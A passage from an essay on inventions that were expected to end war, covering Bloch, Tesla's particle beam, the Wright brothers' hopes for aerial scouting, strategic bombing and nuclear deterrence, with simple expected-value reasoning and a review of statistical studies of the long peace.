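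His critics mostly answered the popular version of his argument. When he died in 1902, The Spectator (1902) objected that France and Germany had fought to a decision in 1870–71, which it thought answered all his theories. But he took that war as his baseline and argued that weapons had changed since. The magazine's criticism that he knew nothing of naval warfare was stronger, since the blockade did a good deal to wear Germany down. The Spectator's *The Waste of War* (1914), published on 5 December, declared that events had shown the "complete unsoundness" of his calculations. It was right that war had come, but by then trenches ran from the North Sea to Switzerland and the armies were stuck, as he had forecast.

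In terms of the attack rule, Bloch argued that p had fallen close to zero for both sides and C had risen sharply. If the governments of 1914 had accepted this, few of them would have expected to gain by attacking, but their generals still believed in the attack. A strong defence won't deter an attacker who doesn't believe in it, even though it will kill many of his men.

### Tesla's wall of power

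In *A Machine to End War*, a *Liberty* article he dictated to the journalist George Sylvester Viereck, Nikola Tesla explained why he had given up the idea that a terrible enough weapon would end war. "I underestimated man's combative instinct," he said, and he thought it would take more than a century to breed out. He probably meant "breed" literally, since the article looks forward to universal eugenics. He argued that war could be ended by making every nation, weak or strong, able to defend itself, but not by outlawing war or disarming the strong.

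PBS, which reproduces the article, dates it to February 1937, but it was probably published in February 1935. The editor's note says Tesla was in his seventy-eighth year, and by February 1937 he was eighty. Tesla also imagines life a century ahead and gives the year as 2035.

Tesla's machine would fire tiny particles from a large power plant in a stream thinner than a hair. He insisted that it was not a death ray, because rays spread out. He reckoned that all the energy used in New York City, turned into rays, could not kill a man twenty miles away. Particles would stay together and deliver thousands of horsepower to one spot. He said such a plant could destroy "anything, men or machines" within 200 miles, which would put a wall around the country. He argued that "if no country can be attacked successfully, there can be no purpose in war."

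He never demonstrated it, and no army has fielded a particle-beam weapon since. The Earth's curvature alone makes the claimed range doubtful. A beam of fast particles travels in a nearly straight line, so one that starts out level from the shore would be about 8 kilometres above the sea at 200 miles, far above any ships or soldiers. Even from a tower 100 metres high, the sea drops out of sight after about 22 miles. Air would also slow and scatter the particles.

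Tesla understood why earlier defences had failed to bring peace. He wrote that every device useful for defence had also been useful for aggression, which cancelled its value. He thought his own invention was an exception because nations could use it "chiefly for defense". Yet he wrote in the same article that battleships could carry some of the equipment, and that war at sea might therefore continue. He was confident that a plant on shore would always outmatch one on a ship. He may be right, but a battleship could still use the weapon against an enemy's merchant ships, which would have no plant. He also thought there might be several destructive wars before the world accepted his invention.

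### When a defence prevents war

Fulton's boats, Lake's submarines and Tesla's beam share a fault. The owner of a weapon that can sink ships off one coast can usually carry it to another coast and sink ships there.

Under the attack rule, submarines can prevent an invasion and also make a different war worth starting. Suppose that a government has a 0.6 chance of taking a province worth 100 by invasion, and would lose 40 in the attempt. Its neighbour buys submarines, which cut that chance to 0.2. The expected prize is now 20, less than the expected losses, so the government doesn't invade. But it has submarines too. If it thinks that sinking its neighbour's merchant ships would give it a 0.4 chance of getting the province, with losses of only 15, it expects a net gain of 25.

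A defence that can't travel avoids this problem, but it can still make its owner more willing to attack. Suppose only one country has Tesla's wall. Without the wall, it would expect to lose 80 in a war, including 30 from its neighbour's attacks on its cities. It would expect to gain only 60, so it would stay at peace. Behind the wall it would lose only 50, so it would attack. To prevent this, both countries would have to build the wall at about the same time. Tesla wanted every nation to have one, but he had no plan for getting them all built together.

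The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that peace is safest when defending is easier than attacking and weapons for defence look different from weapons for attack. A nervous government can then arm itself without frightening its neighbours into arming too. Fixed forts come closest to being clearly defensive. Submarines are much harder to recognise as defensive, since the neighbours can't tell from looking at one whether it will stay in the harbour. Keir Lieber, also a political scientist, replied in *War and the Engineers* (2005) that most weapons serve both purposes and that leaders have seldom decided on war because of the balance between attack and defence.

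Even a good fixed defence protects only the places it covers. France's Maginot Line, a chain of forts along the German border, did much of its job in 1940, because the main German attack went through Belgium and Luxembourg instead. That September Hitler put off his invasion of Britain because he had not beaten the Royal Air Force and the Royal Navy stood in the way. Deterrence by denial worked against the invasion, but he went on bombing British cities and sinking British ships.

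Ukraine has come closest to carrying out Fulton's plan. It had almost no navy when Russia invaded in 2022, and from that autumn it attacked Russian warships with missiles and small, cheap, uncrewed boats full of explosives. It sank several ships, and Russia moved most of the rest from Crimea to ports further east. Ukraine could then export grain by sea again without Russia's permission, which is close to what Fulton meant by liberty of the seas, but the war on land continued. In November 2025 Ukraine used the same kind of boat off the Turkish coast to hit two tankers on their way to load Russian oil.

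## No more surprise attacks: the Wright brothers

Orville Wright also expected his invention to favour defenders, by showing them what was coming. He explained how in a letter to C. M. Hitchcock on 21 June 1917, which Smithsonian Education's *Flight's Future* reproduces. He and his brother Wilbur, he wrote, had thought the aeroplane would make further wars "practically impossible". His reasoning had four steps:

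1. Aeroplanes watch both armies, so each commander knows what the other is doing.
2. The enemy sees any army that gathers for a surprise attack, so the attack fails.
3. Without surprise, a country can beat another of equal size only by wearing it out.
4. No government would start a war that it knew it had to win that way.

Orville wrote this nearly three years into a war of exactly that kind. He thought the aeroplane had worked, since neither side could win when each could see the other, and he expected the war to go on for years unless something changed. That spring he had written in *Harper's Magazine*, which went to print a few days before the United States joined the war, that if governments had foreseen the "devastating deadlock", "they would never have entered upon the war", as quoted by HistoryNet. He thought civilised countries would hesitate next time. John Lienhard, in the University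 of Houston's *Orville Wright and Flight*, finds Orville "a bit smug" about having helped the cause of peace.

The argument covers only countries of equal size. When one country is larger, aerial scouting can make war more likely, because ambush is one of the few effective tactics a small army has against a big one. Suppose a large country has a 0.7 chance of taking a province worth 100, in a war that costs it 80 whether it wins or loses. It expects to lose 10, so it doesn't attack. If its aeroplanes can find the small army's ambushes and its chance rises to 0.85, it expects to gain 5, so it has a reason to attack.

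### What the brothers told their customers

Orville wrote in his letter that he and Wilbur had believed this from the beginning. But their statements from before 1914 are mostly about selling a scouting machine to an army.

In January 1905 the Wright brothers offered their airplane to their congressman, R. M. Nevin, for "scouting and carrying messages in time of war" (Wright and Wright 1905). The War Department's board replied with what looks like a form letter telling them to return when the machine worked, although they had flown it 105 times the year before. A week before the offer to Nevin, they had written to a British officer, suggesting that a government that bought immediately might have a lead of several years over governments that waited, according to Fred Kelly's biography *The Wright Brothers* (online at Dayton History Books).

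Orville's argument requires the opposite, that both armies have aeroplanes. If only one has them, it can watch the other from the air and still attack by surprise.

Octave Chanute, a Chicago engineer who advised the brothers, recommended in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright* (1905) that they sell their machine to one government that would keep the secret "and thus promote peace". He didn't explain why other governments should feel safer. Wilbur replied in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1905) that the brothers did not want the moral responsibility of choosing a government, since they had "no means of knowing how it will use the invention". Chanute (1906) conceded that although the machine would deter an attack on a peaceable nation, that nation might also use it to attack its neighbours.

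By then the brothers had signed a contract with some wealthy Frenchmen who meant to give the machine to their country for use in war. In a letter reproduced by Mississippi State University (1906), Wilbur wrote that the price was a million francs and that the brothers had promised to supply nobody else until three months after delivery. After that he hoped for "free trade in flying machines". If every army had bought one, each could have watched the others, as Orville's argument requires, but the reason Wilbur gave was that the brothers might earn all the money they cared for. He also saw that rivalry could increase sales, and had told Chanute in November 1905 that if the French had a practical machine, other European governments would have to come to the brothers at once. The French deal fell through in 1906, and the US Army became their first military customer.

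In public, too, the brothers talked about the aeroplane's uses in war. *Another Hope Fading*, an undated newspaper item from these years in Utah Digital Newspapers, quotes them as saying that the aeroplane's "chief value" would be for warfare, for scouting or dropping explosives. Wilbur told a motoring magazine in 1908 that every army would have hundreds of aeroplanes, which would harass the enemy and replace cavalry, according to Papers Past's *Aerial Locomotion*. When a New York reporter asked the brothers in 1910 whether flying machines would drop bombs on people, Wilbur answered, "You never can tell," according to *Kate Carew's Interview*.

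Some evidence supports Orville's memory. He wrote that the French Peace Society had given the brothers medals, and the film archive CriticalPast lists a 1908 gold medal from an "International Peace Society". So other people linked the aeroplane with peace before the war, and the brothers may have done so in private. But Orville's earliest dated claim of this kind seems to be in *Flying Machines and the War* (Kelly, 1915), a July *Collier's* interview in which he said the aeroplane would prevent war by making it too expensive. By then the armies in France had been stuck in trenches for about nine months. Wilbur had died in 1912, so only Orville could say what both had thought.

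### Ten thousand aeroplanes

Ten days after the letter to Hitchcock, the *New York Times* ran an interview with Orville. Sunday Magazine's *Orville Wright Says 10,000 Airplanes Would End the War Within Ten Weeks* reprints its headline. Orville gave his reasons to a *Kansas City Star* reporter, in an article preserved by Utah Digital Newspapers. "The airplane has produced the deadlock," he said. "The airplane can end it." He estimated that each side had about 3,500 planes in service on the Western Front. With several thousand more, he said, the Allies could drive every German plane out of the sky. German artillery would lose the airmen who directed its fire, and German generals could no longer see the Allies massing troops, so surprise attacks would work again.

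This is consistent with the letter but weakens its argument. Aeroplanes rule out a quick win only while both sides can use them to watch each other. A government that expects to blind its enemy can hope for a quick win again, which gives it a reason to attack. Germany acted on this on 22 June 1941, when its air force opened the invasion of the Soviet Union by destroying more than a thousand Soviet planes in a day, most of them on the ground.

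Orville's ten thousand planes never arrived. Congress voted $640 million for aircraft in July 1917, and the *Kansas City Star* article appeared under an introduction promising 25,000 battle planes in Europe within ten months. American factories built about 12,000 planes by the armistice in November 1918, but most were trainers. The only combat plane they built in large numbers was the DH-4, a British design, and the first American-built ones flew over the front in August 1918. At the armistice, American squadrons at the front had 740 planes, most of them French-built. Some historians partly blame the Wrights, whose patent lawsuits had discouraged other American manufacturers for a decade, though others doubt that the suits mattered much.

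So nobody tested the prediction at full scale. Britain and France had more planes at the front than Germany in 1918, but they never cleared the sky of German planes.

### What the scouts saw in 1914

Orville was right that aeroplanes could spoil a plan for a quick win. The best example is from September 1914, the war's second month. Germany planned to beat France within weeks by sweeping through Belgium and round the French armies. On 3 September, British and French airmen reported that the German First Army, on the outer edge of the sweep, had turned south-east instead of going round Paris, which exposed its flank to the troops in the city. A marked map found on a dead German officer also indicated the turn.

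The French attacked the flank of the German First Army on 5 September. As it turned to meet them, a gap of about thirty miles opened between it and the next German army. On 9 September German airmen saw British columns marching into the gap, and the Germans retreated. Scouts had helped the French to attack and then the Germans to escape. The battle, known as the Battle of the Marne, ended Germany's hope of a short war in the west.

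Aeroplanes were one of several sources of information, though, and they had much less to do with the four years of deadlock that followed. The trenches reached the sea in the autumn of 1914, when the armies had only a few hundred planes between them. Machine guns, artillery and barbed wire would have stopped even a surprise attack across open ground.

The governments of 1914 also had scouting planes before they went to war. Italy had used them against the Turks in Libya in 1911. According to *Girding for Battle*, the US Army held its first war games with aeroplanes in August 1912, and the planes carried wireless sets. Perhaps, as Orville thought, governments had not grasped what scouting would do. But if Förster is right that Moltke and Kitchener expected a long war, foreseeing a deadlock was not enough to stop them.

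### Learning to hide

Armies began learning to hide from aeroplanes before the First World War. In the British manoeuvres of September 1912, General James Grierson beat Douglas Haig, later the British commander on the Western Front, partly by keeping his troops out of sight of Haig's airmen.

The French army set up a camouflage section in 1915, and other armies followed. Troops marched at night and hid in woods and villages by day. Gunners hung nets over their guns and built dummy guns to mislead enemy photographers. Each side also sent up fighters to shoot down the other's scout planes. Before attacking Verdun in February 1916, the Germans hid their infantry in deep concrete shelters and tried to keep French planes away with their own patrols. Bad weather also helped hide the preparations.

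In the summer of 1917 Orville told the *Kansas City Star* that there was no longer any chance to mass men for a surprise attack. That November the British hid nearly four hundred tanks in woods and ruined villages near Cambrai, brought them forward in the dark and broke through some of the strongest German trenches in a morning. Ten days later a German counter-attack surprised the British and won back most of the ground. Before the Battle of Amiens in August 1918, the Allies secretly moved the whole Canadian Corps, about 100,000 men, into the line. They flew bombers overhead to cover the noise of the tanks. The attackers advanced up to eight miles on the first day.

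Surprise was still possible with thousands of aeroplanes in the sky, but it seldom produced a quick win. In March 1918 Germany attacked with far more force than the British expected and advanced about forty miles, but came no nearer to winning the war. Orville's claim that evenly matched sides could win only by wearing each other out was more accurate than his claim that they could no longer surprise each other.

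Seeing an attack coming also doesn't always prevent it. Satellites photographed Russian troops massing around Ukraine in the winter of 2021–22, and the American government spent weeks warning the world that Russia was preparing to invade. Russia, a much larger country than Ukraine, invaded anyway. Even with drones watching the front day and night, Ukrainian troops surprised Russia in August 2024 by crossing into its Kursk region.

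### From scouts to bombers

Airmen who could see the enemy soon wanted to attack him. In November 1911 an Italian pilot in Libya threw small bombs from his plane, apparently the first time anyone had done so in war. German airships began bombing Britain in January 1915, and German aeroplanes followed. On 13 June 1917, eight days before Orville's letter to Hitchcock, a daylight raid by German aeroplanes killed 162 people in London.

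Orville didn't expect much from bombing. He told the *Kansas City Star* that anti-aircraft guns kept planes above two miles, and that anyone who had flown at that height knew how hard it was to hit anything. He made an exception for large targets such as the Krupp arms works at Essen. In a letter of 1 August 1917, quoted in the magazine *Mayday*, he hoped the Allies would not copy the "barbarous policy" of bombing civilians for no military gain.

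German air raids killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the war, fewer than died on an average day on the Western Front, but they convinced many soldiers and politicians that much worse was coming. The Italian general Giulio Douhet, in *The Command of the Air* (1921), argued that nothing could stop a fleet of bombers, which should ignore the enemy's army and attack its cities with explosives, fire and gas. He reckoned that ten planes carrying two tons each could destroy everything inside a circle 500 metres across. He thought the people would soon force their government to give in, and that wars might be more humane because they would be so short. Billy Mitchell, an American general who had commanded air units in France, was more interested in bombing factories and railways. In *Winged Defense* (1925) he too expected the destruction, or just the threat of it, to make long wars impossible.

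Orville had expected aeroplanes to keep the peace because any war would be long, whereas Douhet expected the next one to be over in days. Deterrence now depended on the threat of punishment, and therefore on Nobel's old hope that rulers would recoil from what they could do to each other.

Stanley Baldwin, a senior British minister and former prime minister, gave the most famous warning about air attack in the House of Commons on 10 November 1932. He said that "the bomber will always get through" and that the only defence was to attack, which meant killing women and children faster than the enemy did. He was speaking in a debate on disarmament and was not recommending this strategy. He hoped that young people would decide to get rid of the bomber.

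Britain began expanding its air force in 1934, partly to deter Germany. Its planners had estimated from First World War raids that each ton of bombs would kill or injure about fifty people. In 1937 they estimated that German bombers could drop 600 tons a day for sixty days, causing 1.8 million casualties, a third of them deaths.

Fear on this scale mostly affected governments that wanted to avoid war. It made British ministers more willing to give way over Czechoslovakia in 1938. In March 1939 Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, threatened to bomb Prague, and the Czech president signed his country over that night. In the attack rule, the threat had raised the expected losses from resisting, so Hitler got the prize without fighting a war. British and French bombers did not frighten him enough to stop him from invading Poland that September.

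Baldwin's forecast was already out of date, because British scientists had begun work on radar in 1935. By 1940 a chain of radar stations could detect bombers approaching across the Channel in time for fighters to meet them. Radar took away surprise, as Orville had thought the airplane would, and it helped Britain win the air battle that summer. Bombers still got through at night, when the fighters couldn't find them.

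### The bombing of cities from 1939 to 1945

For the first months of the war Britain and Germany mostly avoided bombing each other's cities, which may owe something to fear of retaliation. It didn't last beyond 1940. These are rough estimates of how many people bombing killed:

| Country | Killed by bombing, 1939–45 |
|---|---|
| Germany | 350,000 to 600,000 |
| Japan, before August 1945 | About 200,000 |
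| Britain | About 60,000 |
| France, mostly by Allied bombs | About 60,000 |
| Italy | About 60,000 |

The worst raids killed tens of thousands in a night or two. Firestorms killed about 37,000 people in Hamburg in July 1943 and about 25,000 in Dresden in February 1945. On the night of 9–10 March 1945, American bombers burned down a large part of Tokyo and killed perhaps 80,000 to 100,000 people, probably more than any other conventional air raid in history. More than 55,000 men of Britain's Bomber Command also died, nearly half of those who flew with it.

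The planners' casualty estimate had been far too high, partly because nobody dropped gas on a European city, although both sides had plenty. In Britain each ton of German bombs killed or seriously injured about two people. Fear of retaliation probably had something to do with the absence of gas attacks, which is the best evidence that air forces deterred anything in this war. But gas was only one of the weapons they could drop, and neither side lost the war by giving it up.

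Bombed civilians did not force their governments to surrender. After the war the US Strategic Bombing Survey, a government commission, interviewed nearly 4,000 German civilians. Bombing had left them exhausted and less confident of victory, but they had kept working as long as they had the means. The Survey thought this had a lot to do with living in a police state. In Japan, 64 per cent of the people it questioned said that before the surrender they had felt unable to go on, and more of them blamed air attack than anything else. This was close to the collapse Douhet had predicted, but Japanese civilians had no way to make their government stop, and it fought on through five months of fire raids.

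British leaders could have learned some of this from their own cities. In 1942, scientists who had studied Hull and Birmingham after German raids reported no panic in either city. Yet that spring Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, cited Hull to argue for bombing German workers out of their homes, which he thought would break their spirit.

The best case for Douhet is the Netherlands. On 14 May 1940 German bombers killed about 850 people in Rotterdam, the Germans threatened to do the same to Utrecht, and the Dutch army surrendered that evening. But German troops were already deep inside the country. The political scientist Robert Pape, in *Bombing to Win* (1996), compared the main bombing campaigns up to the Gulf War of 1991 and concluded that hurting civilians hardly ever makes a government give in. He argued that bombing works when it convinces leaders that their armies can't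 hold the territory in dispute. His critics think he underrates the other effects of bombing, but few of them defend Douhet.

Orville lived to see all of this. Mayday quotes a letter of 28 August 1946, a year after Hiroshima, in which he recalled his old hope that flying would end war. He now doubted that it could, even with the help of the atomic bomb, because he thought ambitious rulers would give up everything their people had, including their lives, "to gain a little personal fame". In terms of the attack rule, the ruler who decides on war gets much of V, while other people bear most of C.

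## The atomic bomb and the long absence of great-power war

No great power has fought an all-out war against another in the eighty-one years since Hiroshima, a period nearly twice as long as the peace of 1871 to 1914. If China counted as a great power in 1950, when its troops fought the Americans in Korea, the period began in 1953 and has lasted seventy-three years. This is by far the best evidence that a weapon can do what its inventors hoped. Orville Wright had doubted in 1946 that even the atomic bomb would restrain ambitious rulers. The disputes between the United States and the Soviet Union over Berlin and Cuba were at least as serious as those that had led earlier powers to war, but the two countries did not go to war over either.

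### What the bomb's makers expected

Niels Bohr and J. Robert Oppenheimer both hoped that the bomb would help end war. They thought it would make war so dangerous that governments would have to cooperate, and that this cooperation, rather than fear alone, would lead to peace.

Bohr, a Danish physicist who escaped from his occupied country in 1943, advised the American and British bomb builders. In a memorandum of 3 July 1944, which he later quoted in an open letter to the United Nations that the Nuclear Museum reproduces, he wrote that the weapon would "completely change all future conditions of warfare". Unless governments agreed in good time on how to control it, he warned, any advantage it gave might be "outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security". In 1944 he asked Churchill and Roosevelt to raise the matter with the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready, and they turned him down.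 Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, recalled in The New York Review of Books that Bohr's first serious question on arriving was whether the bomb was really big enough, by which Bohr seems to have meant big enough to leave governments no choice.

In a speech to the Los Alamos scientists on 2 November 1945, which the laboratory published as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023), Oppenheimer said he hoped governments could learn to cooperate by starting with atomic energy. It was a new field with few vested interests and a tradition of scientists working across borders. He called this a "pilot plant", the small trial factory that engineers build before the real one. He didn't think the bomb itself would bring peace. He expected bombs to be cheap for any strong nation that wanted them, and he thought they helped the attacker more than the defender. He proposed a joint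 atomic energy commission that heads of state could not overrule, a compulsory exchange of scientists, and "that no bombs be made". He was discouraged by articles suggesting that nations outlaw the bomb and then go back to "having a good, clean war".

Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, made no promise of peace. *A Petition to the President of the United States*, which he and 69 colleagues signed, was dated 17 July 1945 and asked the president not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had first published his terms and Japan had refused them. It warned that a country that used the bomb first might be "opening the door to an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale".

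Szilard had also asked Edward Teller, another Hungarian-born physicist, who later did much to develop the hydrogen bomb, for support. Teller declined in a letter that Atomic Archive publishes as *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945) and dates 4 July. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Martian perspectives* (2012), cites a copy in Oppenheimer's papers dated 2 July. Teller thought that nobody could outlaw any one weapon, because the more decisive it was, "the more surely it will be used in any real conflict". He thought the only hope was to get rid of war by convincing everybody that the next one would be fatal. "For this purpose actual combat use might even be the best thing," he wrote.

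Nobel had expected the prospect of horror to be enough to end war, but Teller thought people might have to see it happen. Rather than claim peace as his motive, Teller wrote that he had worked on the bomb "because the problems interested me" and that he had "no hope of clearing my conscience".

Teller's prediction about decisive weapons has been wrong so far. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, and the Soviet Union did not use them in Afghanistan, though none of those wars went as they wished. Wellerstein quotes Teller's memoirs, written about five decades later, in which Teller no longer agreed with his letter and thought the scientists should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo.

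The cooperation that Bohr and Oppenheimer wanted never came. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control in 1946 and tested its own bomb in August 1949. After that, if the bomb was to prevent a war, it would have to do so while two hostile governments had it.

### Armed forces whose purpose is to avert wars

Bernard Brodie, a 35-year-old naval theorist at Yale, had already worked out how that might happen. He stopped studying sea power within days of Hiroshima to write about the bomb, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*.

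Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, began with the inadequacy of defence against atomic bombs. On the best day of Britain's defence against German flying bombs, in August 1944, the British shot down 97 out of 101. Brodie pointed out that if the other four had been atomic bombs, the surviving Londoners would not have considered the record good. He concluded that the chief purpose of the American military had been to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

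He did not think the bomb would do this automatically. In passages that Arms Control Wonk (2012) quotes, he wrote that a bomb its owner could use without fear of retaliation "will clearly encourage aggression". He therefore argued that the United States should first guarantee that it could hit back after an attack. He also expected the bomb to deter direct attacks on great powers "without preventing the political crises out of which wars generally develop", which is broadly what happened over the next eighty years.

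### What nuclear deterrence needs

This kind of deterrence works only if both sides are vulnerable, can strike back after being hit, reliably control their weapons, and have leaders who weigh the costs.

**Mutual vulnerability** means that neither side can protect its people. A hydrogen bomb can destroy a city, so even a defence that stops nine bombs in ten fails. Under the attack rule, a very small chance of retaliation can then be enough to deter an attack. Suppose the government that expects to gain 60 and lose 40 would lose a further 10,000 if its neighbour retaliated. A 1 in 500 chance of retaliation adds 20 to its expected losses, which cancels its net gain. When the threatened damage was 100, the chance had to reach 1 in 5. A leader can therefore be badly wrong about who would win, and doubt that the neighbour would dare to retaliate, and still have good reason not to attack.

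Leaders can also foresee the destruction a nuclear war would cause. In *Living with Nuclear Weapons* (1983), the Harvard Nuclear Study Group suggested that the rulers of 1914 would have drawn back from war if a crystal ball had shown them Europe in 1918, and that nuclear weapons act as such a crystal ball. These weapons come close to what Nobel described, because the destruction would be nearly instant and fall on both sides, and everyone knows this in advance.

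**Second-strike capability** is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Suppose two states each keep a hundred bombers on known airfields, and a surprise attack would destroy 98 of them. The attacker then faces two bombers and may shoot both down. In a crisis, each government has a reason to strike first, even if it doesn't want a war, because it fears the other may do so. Suttner raises this objection to Nobel in Larsen's story. The reason to strike first disappears if each state also has missiles the other can't find. American bombers were exposed to surprise attack in the 1950s. In November 1960 the submarine *George Washington* went on patrol with sixteen nuclear missiles. Missile submarines arguably kept the peace, as Simon Lake had hoped submarines would, though they could now destroy distant cities.

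In nuclear crises, having weapons that would survive a first strike seems to matter more than having a larger arsenal. In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins found that states with an assured second strike tended to get their way, but found too little evidence to conclude that states with larger arsenals did. The finding is tentative because there have been few such crises.

Reliable command means that the weapons go off when the government orders it and never otherwise. These two aims conflict, because a lock that stops a rogue officer may also stop a loyal one after an attack has destroyed the capital.

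The hardest requirement to check is that **leaders weigh the costs**. A nuclear war would threaten their own lives and capitals, but even that may not deter them. In October 1962 Fidel Castro urged the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to use nuclear weapons first if the Americans invaded Cuba. Khrushchev refused, but Castro had made the request even though Cuba would hardly have survived a nuclear war.

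No weapon before 1945 left both sides as vulnerable as nuclear weapons do, or let both retaliate on such a scale after being attacked. Poison gas came closest, but it could not have destroyed a country. The failures of Gatling, Nobel and Maxim therefore don't show that nuclear deterrence must fail too.

### Counting wars between nuclear states

Political scientists have tested the idea that nuclear weapons prevent war by counting wars between pairs of countries, year by year. India and Pakistan in 1999 count as one observation, and so do Botswana and Costa Rica in the same year. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) found that the odds of war drop steeply when both countries have nuclear weapons and rise when only one does. It also found that nuclear states take more risks in smaller disputes with each other.

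One calculation found that pairs of nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war, an effect so large that it was hard to believe. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller repeated the calculation in *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation* (2013) and reported that a computational error had exaggerated the effect by a factor of several million. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), they used methods they considered more suitable and found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs. Pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level conflict but were not more likely to go to war, apparently because countries widen their interests once they have the bomb.

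The raw counts explain why the answer is so fragile. Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, took them from Rauchhaus's data:

| | Pair-years | Wars |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries nuclear | 805 | 0 |
| All other pairs | 454,814 | 62 |

The other pairs had about one war in every 7,300 pair-years. At that rate, the expected number of wars in the nuclear pairs' 805 pair-years is 0.11, so the chance of seeing none is about 90 per cent even if the bomb has no effect. A common statistical remedy for empty cells, adding half a case to each cell, makes nuclear pairs look about four and a half times as prone to war as the rest. (Beiser-McGrath gives six times, but he calculated that from rounded figures.) Counting a single war between nuclear states would make their rate about nine times that of the other pairs.

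But that rate comes mostly from countries with no reason or means to fight each other, so it is a poor guide to how the Cold War would have gone without the bomb. If 200 of the 805 pair-years belong to real rivals, and each pair of rivals would have gone to war once every fifty years on average without nuclear weapons, we would expect four wars, and the chance of none would be under 2 per cent. Whether the record is impressive depends almost entirely on these guesses about the rivals.

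Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, make a similar criticism of Rauchhaus and of Bell and Miller. Of the 44 pairs of nuclear states they count between 1954 and 2010, 25 had no conflict, and many of these, like France and Britain, were allies.

### How long a peace has to last

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, used the sizes and dates of wars to examine whether the years since 1945 have been unusually peaceful compared with the previous century.

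His data cover 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He called a war large if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths, which meant at least 26,625. There were 19 large wars up to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and only five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

Such a lull can still be luck, because wars vary so much in size. In a follow-up, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), Clauset imagines that Americans' heights vary as much as war deaths do, while their average height stays the same. About 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone walking down a line of these people would pass many tiny ones in a row and might conclude that there were no giants left.

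To see how often luck produces a long peace, he simulated many histories, keeping the wars' real starting dates but drawing each war's size at random from the real sizes. About 62 per cent of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and peaceful as 1940 to 2003. The peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before he could tell it from chance. Even if no large war occurred after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter.

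This doesn't show that the risk of war has stayed the same. The test is weak, because it would need another century to detect that large wars had become half as frequent, and Clauset acknowledges that it can rule out only a dramatic change. He told Nautilus, in *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, that a model with information on who fought, where and why might detect a change sooner. The test also counts every war between states anywhere, including the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s, when neither country had the bomb, whereas Brodie's claim was only about attacks on great powers.

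Other researchers look for the date at which wars changed. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) reports candidates from the 1830s to 1994, though 1950 recurs. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) starts from the 1950 estimate and tries to sharpen it by tracking how often books use the word "anti-war". This works only if the word's use and the pattern of wars changed at the same time. *Pi-Change* (2026) reports breaks at the two world wars and takes them as support for the long peace. But the researchers had given their algorithm 1914 and 1939 as likely dates beforehand, and a weapon first used in 1945 can't have caused a break in 1939.

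A break around 1950 would fit the bomb as the cause, but it would fit other causes equally well, such as the founding of NATO in 1949. The political scientist John Mueller argued in *Retreat from Doomsday* (1989) that the great powers no longer wanted war and would have kept the peace without nuclear weapons. The obvious objection is that the First World War did not stop them from fighting again two decades later. Mueller answers that most Europeans had already turned against war after the first war, and that the Second World War in Europe happened because of Hitler.

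### Wars that deterrence did not stop

Brodie's reservation about political crises turned out to be important. The United States and the Soviet Union armed and financed opposite sides in Korea, Vietnam, Angola and Afghanistan, in wars that killed several million people. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) adds such indirect conflicts to the usual data and finds that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to fight them. The bomb may not be the whole reason, since countries that can afford it also tend to have interests and clients all over the world.

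The American political scientist Glenn Snyder suggested in 1965 that the bomb might encourage smaller wars. If both sides are sure that neither will use nuclear weapons, each can risk a limited fight. Scholars call this the stability–instability paradox, and they often cite the 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan as an example.

In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops occupied mountain posts on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India drove them out in weeks of fighting that killed more than a thousand people, but its forces did not cross the line. *Restraining Kargil* (Gerchicoff, 2013) credits nuclear deterrence with keeping the war small. India's army chief at the time, V. P. Malik, said instead that India's leaders held back because they wanted international support. The political scientist Sumit Ganguly replies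 that an angry public and a coming election would have outweighed foreign opinion, so Pakistan's bomb must have been what restrained India. Bailo and Goldsmith think the evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

They also tested the paradox on India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. For each pair, they combined other countries' records into a comparison case to estimate how much conflict there would have been without the bomb. Only one pair fitted the paradox.

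Nuclear states have seldom fought each other directly. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan*, written before 2025, counted only Kargil and the 1969 border clashes between China and the Soviet Union. That count leaves out the Soviet pilots who secretly fought Americans over Korea. The article also lists two attacks on nuclear states by countries without the bomb, Egypt and Syria's attack on Israel in 1973 and Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Both attackers presumably judged, correctly, that their enemy would not use nuclear weapons over what was at stake. In terms of Glaser's addition to the attack rule, the possible damage was huge, but they put the chance of it close to zero.

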